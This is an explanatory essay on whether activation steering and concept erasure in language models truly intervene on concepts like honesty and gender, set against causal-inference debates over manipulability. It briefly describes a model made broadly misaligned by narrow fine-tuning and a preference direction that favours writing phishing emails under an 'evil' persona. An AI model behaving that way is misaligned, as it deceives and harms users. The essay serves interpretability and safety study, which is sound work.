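# What it means to intervene on a concept like honesty or gender inside a model

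## Steering, concept erasure and what counts as an intervention

Activation steering and concept erasure change how a language model behaves without retraining it. As the model turns input text into output text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Steering adds something to the activations while the model runs, and erasure removes something from them. Researchers choose what to add or remove to match a concept such as refusal, honesty or gender, and they usually describe the result using the concept's ordinary name.

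In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) extracted a single "honesty direction" from a language model and report that steering along it "restores honesty in an emergently misaligned model". That model had become broadly ill-behaved after extra training on a narrow set of risky financial data. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the activations of résumé-screening models to neutralise the directions associated with race and gender. The gap in interview rates between matched candidates fell below 2.5% in every setting they tried.

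The experimenters moved a list of numbers by a stated amount, but it is harder to say what that changed in the model. Saying that an edit made a model honest assumes that honesty is something a person can set, like the temperature of an oven, and that moving the numbers sets it. Karvonen and Marks describe their aim in two ways. They introduce their approach as one that seeks to "remove the model's ability to represent or process demographic attributes altogether", but later say that the edit neutralises the influence of those attributes on decisions "without necessarily erasing all underlying conceptual representations". Their experiments support the second, narrower description. A model with no concept of gender is different from a model whose hiring decisions ignore gender, and it isn't obvious that the same arithmetic could produce both.

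Statisticians and philosophers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. They have argued for decades about whether a person's sex or race can cause anything, since nobody can assign a person's race the way a doctor assigns a pill. Edits inside a model reopen the dispute in an unusual form, because researchers can directly change something in the model, though it may not be the concept they meant to change.

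### Activations, layers and directions

Most language models in use are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

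The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part ("multi-layer perceptron", a small network inside the big one) transforms the vector at its own position. Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so a change at one layer affects everything computed afterwards. Llama-3.3-70B, which Herbster and colleagues used for most of their tests, has 80 layers. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

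A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. If it holds for a concept, an activation's position along the direction roughly indicates how strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activation along the direction makes the model's behaviour show more of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the hypothesis's appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors. Adding the offset from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king" gave a vector close to the one for "queen", so the offset looked like a gender direction. This arithmetic did not work consistently. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on an early test and under 30% on a larger one.

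Some concepts aren't directions. Days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle in the models that researchers have examined. Whether a direction turns up can also depend on how the experimenter defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted this network with *probes*, which are simple classifiers that learn to read an attribute from activations. The probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers used "my disc" and "your disc" as the labels instead, because the network already held the information in that form.

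Lee and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a claim that some concept "is a direction" can't be tested until someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Gender is one of their examples. Some researchers define it by word pairs such as "king" and "queen", others by sentences in which a model has to guess the sex of a nurse. Both groups call the result gender, but the two vectors may differ, so the label is ambiguous even before anyone edits the model.

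A probe can show that a model's activations *contain* a feature, but not that the model's later computation *uses* it, because a vector may hold information that nothing downstream depends on. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires changing the activation and observing what happens. The literature tends to conflate these two claims.

### Three ways to edit an activation

The commonest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. The researcher collects activations from two groups of texts that differ in the concept, averages each group, and takes the difference:

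v = mean(activations in group A) − mean(activations in group B)

For gender, the groups might be descriptions of male and of female applicants. For honesty, *How to train your model organism* (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to adopt an honest persona and then an untruthful one, and took the difference at the last token of the prompt. Any other average difference between the two groups, such as tone or length, also ends up in v, because subtraction doesn't separate the intended difference from the rest. Herbster and colleagues guard against this by making their honest and dishonest prompts identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

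Herbster and colleagues instead fit a classifier and use its weights, which gives nearly the same direction as the averages do. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a variant for femaleness and maleness that counts texts more heavily when the model's output leans strongly one way.

A direction allows three basic edits, which are easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose an activation is h = (2, 1) and the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The *projection* of h on u, meaning how far h lies along u, is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. So h is the sum of 2u, which is (1.2, 1.6), and a remainder of (0.8, −0.6) at right angles to u. All three edits leave the remainder unchanged.

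| Edit | Calculation | Result | Projection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector (here 5u) | (2, 1) + (3, 4) | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Project the direction out | (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Move the projection to a chosen value (here 0.5) | (0.8, −0.6) + (0.3, 0.4) | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.5 |

Adding a vector is steering in the narrow sense, and projecting one out is the simplest form of erasure. *MidSteer* (2026) points out that subtracting twice as much turns erasure into a switch. Here, h becomes (−0.4, −2.2), and its projection changes from 2 to −2.

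The third edit needs a target value, and zero may be a bad choice. Suppose that texts about men have an average projection of 2 and texts about women an average of −1. Zero isn't neutral in this case because it is closer to the average for women. The midpoint is 0.5, and Karvonen and Marks use this kind of target for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer. One method from Herbster and colleagues leaves a token alone if its projection is already on the honest side of a boundary, and otherwise moves the projection to a value typical of honest responses.

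Let k = (0.2, −1.4) be a second activation, with a projection of −1 and the same remainder as h. For example, h and k could represent the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's. Adding 5u changes their projections to 7 and 4, so they stay as far apart as before. Moving the projection to 0.5 turns both into (1.1, −0.2), and from that point on nothing in the model can use this vector to treat the two applicants differently. Steering keeps the difference between applicants that the other two edits remove, which is presumably why the fairness work relies on those edits and so much honesty work relies on steering.

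In real activations, the remainders differ too, and gender may leave traces in them. Researchers therefore define concept erasure relative to a class of predictors. Karvonen and Marks cite a result that if the two groups' activations have the same average, no *linear* classifier can tell the groups apart. A more flexible classifier still might. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), researchers tried to convert the gender encoded in activations of Llama-2-7B to the opposite one, then trained fresh probes to recover the original. On untouched activations, the probes recovered it at 78.1%. After a conversion that matched the group averages, the model gave more probability to words of the new gender in 81.4% of cases, but the probes recovered the original gender at 93.8%. The edit had mostly worked on the model's output while making the original gender easier for a probe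 to recover. The researchers' own method reduced that recovery rate to 63.3%, but it also reduced how well a probe could recover the person's profession by 6.7 points.

A direction can also be good for reading a concept but only middling for controlling it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on sets of 500 concepts in two small models. The difference of averages was among the best ways to detect a concept, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every edit tested for making the model write about it.

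The length of the added vector also matters. *How to train your model organism* increased the strength of its honesty vector step by step and found that the model frequently produced incoherent text once the added vector was longer than a typical activation. An incoherent model tells few lies, but that doesn't make it honest. In the toy example above, 5u is well past this length, at more than twice as long as h.

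### What causal inference means by an intervention

Two frameworks dominate the study of cause and effect in statistics, and a cup of coffee is enough to introduce both.

Suppose Anna wants to know whether afternoon coffee reduces her sleep. Say that on a given Monday she would sleep 5.5 hours if she had the coffee and 7 if she didn't. Statisticians call these two numbers *potential outcomes*. The effect of coffee on that Monday is the difference between them, an hour and a half of lost sleep. She will only ever observe one of the two, and most of the statistics of causation is about making up for the missing one. The idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who used it for field trials in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it beyond randomised experiments in the 1970s. It requires "the hours she would sleep if she had coffee" to be a single number. If "coffee" covers both a double espresso and a decaf,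 and she would sleep for different lengths of time after each, then the potential outcome has no value until someone specifies the drink. An intervention is *well defined* when its description is specific enough that every way of carrying it out has the same effect on the outcome.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the *structural causal model*, which starts from mechanisms instead. It is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its causes. Anna's model might have three variables: W, which is 1 on a busy day and 0 on a quiet one; C, which is 1 if she drinks coffee and 0 if she doesn't; and S, her hours of sleep. If she drinks coffee on busy days and only then, the equation for coffee is C = W. If a busy day also directly shortens her sleep by an hour, the equation for sleep might be S = 8 − W − 1.5C.

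Pearl's *do-operator* defines an intervention in such a model. To compute do(C = 1), we replace the equation C = W with C = 1 and leave the equation for sleep unchanged. On a quiet day, this reduces Anna's sleep from 8 hours to 6.5. On a busy day, do(C = 0) increases it from 5.5 hours to 7. In both cases, coffee reduces her sleep by 1.5 hours. Her sleep diary would show a gap of 2.5 hours, with 5.5 hours on coffee days and 8 on other days, because she drinks coffee on busy days and only then. Setting a variable therefore gives a different answer from observing it. The calculation assumes that we can replace the equation for coffee without changing the equation for sleep.

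A neural network fits this framework closely. Its layers are a set of equations, each computing a vector from earlier ones, and an experimenter can replace any of them and run the rest. The experimenter can also run the same text with and without the edit to see both potential outcomes, which Anna can never do. Setting a projection to 0.5 is a standard do-operation on that projection. Adding 5u is a looser kind of intervention, because it changes the equation for the activation but the activation still depends on the text.

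These edits are clearly well-defined interventions on *activations*, but it is less clear that they are well-defined interventions on gender. The network's equations contain only vectors, so somebody has to decide which function of those vectors counts as gender. This raises the espresso problem again, because projecting a gender direction out and moving it to the midpoint could both reasonably be called "neutralising gender". Karvonen and Marks tried both in preliminary work on the Gemma-3 models. Projecting out damaged the models so severely that they could no longer give valid answers, whereas the midpoint edit left them working, with a loss of between one and four points on a general knowledge test. Because the two edits had such different effects, "neutralise gender" was not yet a well-defined intervention, at least in those models.

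### Attributes of the applicant and traits of the model

Gender and honesty play different roles in these experiments. In the résumé case, gender is a *represented attribute*, a property that the model encodes about somebody in its input. In the steering case, honesty is a *model trait*, a property that people ascribe to the model itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues drew a related distinction in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which popularised much of this work. To locate what they call a concept, they show the model a text and ask it how much of the concept the text contains. To locate what they call a function, such as honesty, they have the model perform it in one condition but not in another, and compare the two.

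*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) provides a clear example of a represented attribute. Using probes on a chatbot, researchers found approximate internal representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, displayed them beside the conversation, and let users change them. Moving the gender setting changes only the chatbot's encoding of the user's gender, so any effect on its later computation is an effect of that encoding. The same is true for the applicant with the edited résumé. The effect of *the applicant's gender* and the effect of *the model's encoding of it* are therefore separate quantities, and an edit to activations gives direct evidence only about the second.

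A represented attribute is convenient to study because it is about something outside the model, so the encoding can be right or wrong about the applicant. The experimenter can also swap the name at the top of the résumé and check whether the internal edit has the same effect as the swap. People disagree about what swapping a name really changes, but it still gives the experimenter something to compare the edit with.

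A trait like honesty allows no such comparison, because no word in the input stands for it. Honesty depends on how a model's assertions relate to what it has grounds to treat as true, over a great many situations. The nearest substitute for such a word is an instruction to be honest, but that is only another way of producing honest answers. If pushing activations along some direction produces more honest answers, the direction might be part of what the model's honesty consists in, or it might be one of many influences on its output. Similarly, a drug that lowered people's inhibitions could make them say true things without making them honest people, and a record of their statements under the drug would not show whether it had also made them more honest.

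It is also unclear which entity a steered trait belongs to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity would have a language model's mental states, if there are any. The candidates include the trained model, the model as it runs in one conversation (a "virtual instance"), and the persona, a stable character that the model adopts. Steering vectors don't change the trained weights, so the old behaviour returns when the experimenter stops adding the vector. Beckmann and Butlin also describe a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a given task. When the model answers as its usual helpful assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but under an "evil" persona it becomes strongly active for phishing. It seems to follow the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. If honesty directions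 work the same way, an experimenter who claims to have made the model honest may only have made it play an honest character while the vector was being added.

One experiment can involve both a represented attribute and a trait of the model. Karvonen and Marks, for example, edit a represented attribute to make the model unbiased, which is a trait. "The edit removed gender" and "the edit removed gender bias" are therefore claims about different things, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. A model may also represent a character in a story as lying without lying itself, so the same word can name either an attribute or a trait. A causal question may have a good answer for the attribute but not for the trait, or vice versa.

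Whether these edits count as interventions on the concepts they are named after depends on how one defines an intervention, and there are four main positions. On the *manipulation view*, only something that could be set to different values for the same unit can be a cause, so "the effect of gender" or "the effect of honesty" has no clear meaning until somebody describes the manipulation. On the *causal-model view*, it is enough for a structural causal model to contain the variable, because the model then defines do(X = x), whether or not anyone could carry it out. On the *constitutive view*, gender consists entirely of things like names, careers and the way others treat a person, so no edit could change it while holding all of those fixed. On the *abstraction view*, a concept is a higher-level description of many activations, and an edit to the activations is an intervention on the concept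 exactly when the detailed causal model and the simplified one predict the same effects.

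## The view that only what can be manipulated can be a cause

The best-known statement of the manipulation view is the statistician Paul Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Holland compares three explanations of why a student did well on an exam: she is a woman, she studied for it, or her teacher coached her. He argues that coaching is clearly a cause but that being a woman can't be one.

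### Why attributes fail Holland's test

The argument uses potential outcomes, like Anna's hours of sleep with and without coffee. For a *unit* u, meaning whatever a treatment can act on, such as a student or a plot of land, the effect of treatment t relative to an alternative c is

Yt(u) − Yc(u)

Suppose Maria would score 80 with coaching and 70 without it. The effect of coaching on Maria is 10 points. Both scores have to exist for the subtraction to mean anything, so it must be possible for Maria to receive either treatment. Holland requires this only in principle, so an experiment that would be unethical or far too expensive still counts.

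For gender instead of coaching, the two numbers would be Maria's score as a woman, which is 80, and her score as a man. Holland denies that the second number exists. He writes that an attribute can change its value only if the unit changes and is no longer the same unit. Each person therefore has a score only for their own gender. "Because she is a woman" can then mean only that women did better than men on average, which is an association. Holland and Donald Rubin summarized the argument as "no causation without manipulation".

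Holland leaves open whether studying can be a cause. A teacher could prevent Maria from studying, but that would be imposed on her, like coaching. Smoking was once a borderline case too. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smokers might differ genetically from non-smokers, and that this difference might explain their lung cancer. Holland takes Fisher to be asking whether smoking was merely a sign of an attribute. One of Fisher's critics answered that cancer rates rose with the amount smoked and were lower among people who had quit. Both facts suggest that a person can smoke more or less, and so that smoking can be a treatment.

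### Glymour's and Marcellesi's objections

The philosopher Clark Glymour commented on the article when it appeared. People say that sex affects pay, and they seem to understand each other. When a philosophical analysis can't accommodate such talk, Glymour wrote, "there is something going on that the analysis has not caught". Kellermann (2006) quoted the remark in *Causation and Manipulation IV* twenty years later, when researchers were still arguing about the question.

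A defender of the manipulation view can reply that people understand each other because the context tells them which manipulation the speaker has in mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, the philosopher James Woodward lists three things that somebody might mean by saying that being female causes discrimination in hiring:

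- Changing an applicant's sex, and leaving her qualifications alone, would change her chances.
- Changing what the employer believes about her sex would change her chances.
- The gap between men and women would shrink if changes in law and custom put an end to biased practices.

Holland prefers the last reading, but Woodward sees no reason to allow only that one. The readings describe different experiments, which would probably have different results. If Woodward is right, Glymour's objection refutes the claim that attributes are never causes, but not the weaker claim that a statement about the effects of being female is incomplete until someone specifies the experiment it describes.

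Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, rejects two premises of the argument that race isn't a cause. One is that race is a necessary property of a person, and the other is that every cause has a defined effect on individuals. In his reconstruction, the first premise implies that nobody could have been of a different race, so claims about what would have happened to someone of a different race can't be true in any interesting way. The effect of race on an individual is therefore undefined, and it follows from the second premise that race isn't a cause.

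Marcellesi argues against the last of these with an example from Holland, who denied that a pupil's achievement in primary school could cause the choice of a secondary school, because it is hard to see how anyone could administer achievement as a treatment. Marcellesi thinks achievement obviously affects the choice, for instance by determining which schools will admit the pupil. He concludes that if the potential-outcomes framework can't describe this, it misses some real causes. A defender could answer that schools rely on recorded marks, which an experimenter could change on a form without changing the pupil. But this answer supports a causal claim about marks rather than achievement.

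Marcellesi rejects the first premise because he thinks Holland moves too quickly from "no experiment could change this" to "this could not have been otherwise". Defining an effect requires only that things could have been otherwise, so he thinks the motto should have been "no causation without counterfactual states". He also describes an experiment that might satisfy the original motto. Thirty days after conception, researchers would randomly assign an embryo's biological traits by genetic engineering and its environment by swapping embryos between mothers. This would be monstrous, but it doesn't seem to break any law of nature. He concedes that the experiment wouldn't assign race if race depends on who one's biological parents are.

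Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that such an experiment would answer the wrong question anyway. Someone who missed out on a job last week isn't asking whether she would have got it had she lived her whole life as a member of another race, since in that life she might never have applied. He also thinks the issue is whether race can vary while a person's other properties stay the same, and that personal identity is a distraction. If being in a different group meant being different in every respect, we couldn't tell whether membership caused an outcome or was only evidence for it.

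This seems a better version of Holland's worry because it doesn't depend on the doubtful premise that nobody could have been of another race, and because it applies to any property that comes bundled with many others, which may well include honesty.

### Which treatment?

Even when something can be manipulated, there may be too many ways to do it, as epidemiologists found with body weight. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, explain the problem through *consistency*, the assumption that if a person received treatment a, the outcome we observed is that person's potential outcome under a (Y = Yᵃ for everyone with A = a). This seemingly obvious assumption requires Yᵃ to be a definite value.

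They illustrate the problem with a man named Zeus who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if the experimenters cause the gain by cutting his exercise, but has no fatal heart attack before 50 if they cause it by feeding him more. "Zeus's outcome if he gains 20 kilograms" is therefore undefined until someone specifies how he gains the weight. Taking a weight-loss pill, by contrast, is a well-defined intervention, because its description doesn't depend on any further choice about diet or exercise.

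Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman had made the same point in 2008. In a passage quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016), they note that an observational study doesn't show how each subject came to have a body mass index of 20, so the outcome "when assigned to a BMI of 20" is too vague to compare with anything. In an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) defines a well-defined intervention relative to a particular outcome Y and population. Each individual must have a unique value of Y under X = x, so an intervention can be well defined for one outcome and not for another.

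In a 2016 article on whether water kills, Hernán considers how precisely a researcher should specify the treatment. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, sets out the refinements one at a time, using the London cholera epidemic of 1854. The question becomes whether a swig of fresh water kills, then a swig from the Broad Street pump, then a swig from that pump between 31 August and 10 September. The researcher must also specify the comparison (drinking only from other pumps) and what happens afterwards (no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts). Hernán advises refining the question until no meaningful vagueness remains. A study of running doesn't have to say whether people ran clockwise round the park, because nobody thinks the direction matters. Hernán and Robins acknowledge that we don't know whether we have specified enough, since we rely on experts to agree on what is irrelevant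 and they can be wrong.

Hernán and Robins openly accept that, under this standard, a researcher who spells out how weight is to change measures the effect of that procedure and no longer the effect of obesity. They suggest that variables such as obesity and poverty describe states, and that states are often too loosely defined for measuring effects. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, by Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, argues that this is unacceptable because it would stop epidemiologists from counting obesity, high blood pressure or being male as causes of disease, and would limit them to studying interventions. Their *Authors' Reply* (2016) to critics adds that the whole approach rests on a notion of intervention that its supporters have left "entirely unclear". Judea Pearl objects in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that causal relations exist whether or not anyone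 intervenes.

The critics have a point about ordinary usage, since it makes sense when doctors say that obesity kills. But the critics haven't established that "the effect of obesity" is one number, and simple arithmetic shows that a measurable quantity can lack a definite effect.

### Two ways to raise cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. The researchers don't know that it is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease in the example, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it.

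Take some invented numbers. Suppose that a change in the two kinds changes a person's risk of heart disease, in percentage points, by

change in risk = 0.3 × (change in LDL) − 0.2 × (change in HDL)

An experimenter raises total cholesterol by 20 units. There are many ways to do that:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | +20 | +6 |
| 0 | +20 | +20 | −4 |
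| +8 | +12 | +20 | 0 |
| +40 | −20 | +20 | +16 |

"The effect of raising total cholesterol by 20" could be any of these, however precisely the experimenter measures the total. Randomisation wouldn't help either. A trial using a drug that happened to work through LDL would show an increase of 6 points, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would reveal that the answer depended on the drug. In their own version of the example, setting total cholesterol to "medium" gives a probability of heart disease of either 0.1 or 0.8. They think an honest answer should give the whole range or state that the effect is indeterminate.

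If LDL and HDL both raised the risk of heart disease by 0.3 points per unit, every row of the table would show an increase of 6, and it would be harmless to talk about the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. But the change in risk for a second disease that depended on LDL alone would still differ from row to row. So whether total cholesterol is a good variable depends on which outcome one wants to explain.

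### A vector is a treatment and "honesty" is its label

An activation edit passes both tests if the experimenter describes it as an edit. "Add this vector, at this strength, to every token at layer 40" is as specific as taking a pill. The same model can also process the same prompt with or without the vector, so each unit can receive either treatment. Holland uses a light switch to explain that trying both treatments in turn shows their effect if the response doesn't depend on when the trial happens and the earlier trial doesn't affect the later one. A person who sits an exam twice breaks the second condition. A model with fixed weights meets both, as long as the experimenter starts each run afresh and controls for the randomness in choosing tokens.

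"Increase the model's honesty" is much more like "increase total cholesterol". The phrase could refer to a vector derived from contrasting honest and untruthful personas, a vector taken from a classifier's weights, an instruction in the prompt, or further training. Nobody has shown that these have the same effects. There is some reason to expect them to differ, because Wu and colleagues, in the comparison described earlier, found that prompting made models write about a concept more successfully than any of the edits did.

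The ambiguity can also arise after someone has fixed a direction. Take the activation h = (2, 1) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, and suppose that u is an honesty direction. Adding (3, 4) gives (5, 5) and raises the projection on u from 2 to 7. Adding (5, 2.5) gives (7, 3.5) and raises the projection by the same amount, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. If a later layer responds to the first number minus the second, it receives 0 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. "Set the honesty projection to 7" therefore doesn't determine the effect unless the experimenter adds that everything at right angles to u stays the same. Most methods do specify this, which makes the arithmetic unambiguous but leaves open why this particular movement should count as honesty.

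Suppose a researcher adds a vector and the share of true answers rises from 60% to 80%. On the manipulation view, the researcher can claim that adding this vector caused the 20-point rise, but can claim that making the model more honest caused it only if other ways of making it more honest would have had the same effect. The cholesterol example suggests testing this by producing the supposed increase in honesty in several ways and comparing their effects on the outcome of interest. Methods that have the same effect on one outcome, such as accuracy on factual questions, could still differ in their effect on another, such as whether the model admits to a mistake.

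### Treating the perception as the cause

Courts and economists kept asking about the effects of race and sex, so supporters of the manipulation view needed a way to address them in discrimination research. In 2011, Rubin and the legal scholar James Greiner proposed that the treatment is the decision-maker's *perception* of a person's race, rather than the race itself. An employer could have believed that the same applicant was of another race, so both potential outcomes exist. In their account, the treatment begins when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, and everything about the applicant up to that moment, including qualifications, is background.

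Hernán and Robins apply the same reasoning to obesity. How a person became obese affects the heart, so "the effect of obesity on heart attacks" is vague. But if the outcome is whether an employer invites an applicant to interview after seeing a résumé and photograph, the treatment is obesity as the employer perceives it. How the applicant became obese may then make no difference.

In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each a stereotypically white or Black name. According to Weinberger, they chose the names from birth-certificate data and surveyed people to find out which race each name suggested. They discarded some names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately African American but that respondents didn't perceive that way. Résumés with white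 names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, the 3.2-percentage-point gap is an effect of the names.

Calling it an effect of *race* takes another step, and there are several accounts of what the step is. Greiner and Rubin would say that the names changed what employers perceived. Marcellesi has three complaints about that answer:

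- It looks ad hoc. If perceived race replaces race, perceived work experience should presumably replace work experience as well.
- When there are many employers, it isn't clear whose perception is supposed to explain a wage gap between groups.
- Something has to cause the perception. If race can't, then perhaps skin colour does, and in that case the employer seems to be discriminating by skin colour, which is only correlated with race.

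The first complaint is not very damaging, since an employer who reads a résumé does respond to perceived experience. The second is more serious, but for explaining wage gaps across a whole economy rather than a single decision. Weinberger adds that race can also affect hiring earlier, because past discrimination may have kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, regardless of what the current employer perceives. Perceived race can therefore replace race in only part of a causal explanation.

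Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered a different repair in 2016. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements of which an experiment can change one or two. The name on a résumé would be such a stick. Weinberger objects that this doesn't explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan picked their names so carefully. They needed names that told employers something about race, which makes a name a proxy for race and not a part of it. (Defenders of the constitutive view would dispute this, as they think that things like names partly make up race.)

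Weinberger's own proposal is that the experiment manipulates a *signal*. Let C be the category, S a signal that reliably tracks it, and Y the outcome. The experimenter sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, and observes Y. The applicant's race stays the same. The result is informative about race because names track race outside the experiment. Weinberger compares this with testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

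Greiner and Rubin recommend much the same experiment as Weinberger for testing whether an employer treated an applicant differently, but they differ over what to call the result. Weinberger also gives a rule for choosing the new value of the signal, and that rule is useful for language models.

### The model as the employer

A model that screens résumés is in the employer's position, and its encoding of an applicant's gender corresponds to the employer's belief. Only one model makes the decision, so it is clear whose perception matters. By editing activations, researchers can change the encoding directly while the applicant stays the same. Experiments on people don't allow such direct access to beliefs. Bertrand and Mullainathan could only influence an employer's beliefs through a name, which may also suggest other things, such as social class.

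Greiner and Rubin's moment of first perception is harder to find in a model, because the model may encode gender across many tokens and layers. This is presumably why Karvonen and Marks edit all of them.

Weinberger's rule helps interpret different edits. In the earlier toy example, moving a man's projection from 2 to −1 gives the value the model would typically have computed for a woman, so the edit corresponds to changing the name. Adding 5u would move the projection to 7, a value no applicant produces, so the model's response would be little evidence of how it treats men and women.

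The midpoint edit, which gives everyone 0.5, resembles a different study. In 2006, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police officers can't identify a driver's race in the dark. Darkness hid the drivers' race, but as Weinberger notes, nobody made them appear to be of another race. The midpoint edit similarly hides gender, at least from any later computation that reads it along that direction.

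Bertrand and Mullainathan discarded names like "Jerome", which carried information about race in birth records that readers in the survey didn't pick up. A probe can likewise recover gender from activations even if the model doesn't use that information. If an edit based on the probe has no effect, the model may not be using gender, or the researchers may have edited a representation of it that the model doesn't use.

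### Is there a similar repair for honesty?

Kellermann pointed out that the appeal to perception makes sense only when somebody else produces the outcome, as an employer does. If the person with the attribute produces it, as Maria does in her exam, the experimenter would have to manipulate her perception of herself, which would commit researchers to a particular and controversial idea of what gender is.

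Honesty is a case of this second sort, because the model produces the answers. An experimenter could change what users believe about the model's honesty, but that would measure the users' trust. A vector made by contrasting two personas may change how the model represents itself. But people who think of themselves as honest sometimes lie, and we would need an argument to show that models are different.

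Weinberger's account of signals is also hard to apply to models. A model's position along the honesty direction could be treated as a signal of honesty that influences its answers. But to show that the position tracks honesty, a researcher needs a way to tell which models are honest that is independent of their answers, as birth records are independent of callbacks. At present the main evidence of honesty is the answers, which are also the outcome the signal is supposed to influence.

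Splitting the attribute into components looks more promising, since it doesn't need an outside observer. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, apply the idea to exam questions. One mathematics question on the SAT, an American university admissions test, was about basketball, and roughly 27% more boys than girls answered it correctly. They consider it conceptually ambiguous to ask how a girl would have done if she had been a boy, so they ask how she would have done with the exposure to sport typical of boys. This intervention is sensible even though the test-taker herself produces the outcome.

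Honesty also has components. A model may avoid asserting what it has reason to think is false, admit when it is unsure, and mention facts that its user would want to know. It would be useful to know whether one vector affects all of these, but although each is more specific than honesty, they are still traits. A school can provide exposure to basketball, whereas an experimenter who wants to change "a tendency to admit uncertainty" must still specify what to change, and will soon be naming a vector again.

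Whether Holland's original argument applies also depends on what counts as the unit. If the unit is the set of trained weights working on a given prompt, it can run with or without the vector and remain the same unit, so the argument does not apply. If the unit is the character the model is playing, the vector may replace a dishonest character with an honest one. No single character would then have both outcomes, and the argument would apply.

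Kellermann suggests giving up on the effect of the attribute and instead comparing how something else affects people who differ in that attribute. In a study of hiring, for example, researchers could randomise whether people apply for a job, and compare the effect of applying for men with its effect for women. A version for models might offer a reward for a false answer. Suppose the reward raises the rate of false answers by 30 percentage points in the unedited model and by 5 when the vector is present. The vector has then reduced the reward's effect by 25 percentage points. This reduction is well defined because both the reward and the vector are treatments. It is also closer to what people usually mean by honesty than the share of true answers in an ordinary test. However, it would still be an effect of that particular vector, and another vector with the same name might not have it.

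## The view that a causal model makes the intervention well defined

Judea Pearl rejects Holland's rule that only manipulable things can be causes. In Pearl's framework, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Sex counts as a cause because height and hormone levels depend on it, even if nobody could describe an experiment that changed a person's sex.

### Pearl's defence of obesity as a cause

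Hernán and Taubman argued that obesity has no definite effect on mortality, because the effect depends on how people gain or lose the weight. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl agrees that diet and exercise affect mortality differently, but he doesn't think this makes the effect of obesity unclear. He takes do(obesity = x) to mean that a person's obesity changes to x while everything else stays the same, including how the body responds to obesity. Pearl would presumably say that cutting Zeus's exercise harms him in two ways, and that only the harm that comes through his weight is an effect of obesity.

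Pearl compares obesity with the air pressure in a tyre. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ties pressure to the volume, amount and temperature of the gas, so nobody can change the pressure without changing at least one of the others. It still makes sense to talk about how tyre pressure affects the ride. Doctors also measure blood pressure because they think it affects the body, although by Hernán and Taubman's standard it would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

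Hernán and Robins treat consistency as an assumption that can fail, but in Pearl's framework it is a theorem. Pearl thinks it appears to fail only when people confuse a state, such as having obesity level x, with the procedure that produced it. A researcher who cares about the procedure can add diet to the model as a variable and compute do(diet = z) instead.

In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) argues that the effects of things we can't manipulate are worth knowing because they help to predict the effects of things we can. He admits that being computable from a model isn't enough to make an effect worth knowing, since whether the model has a prime number of variables is also computable and tells us nothing about the world.

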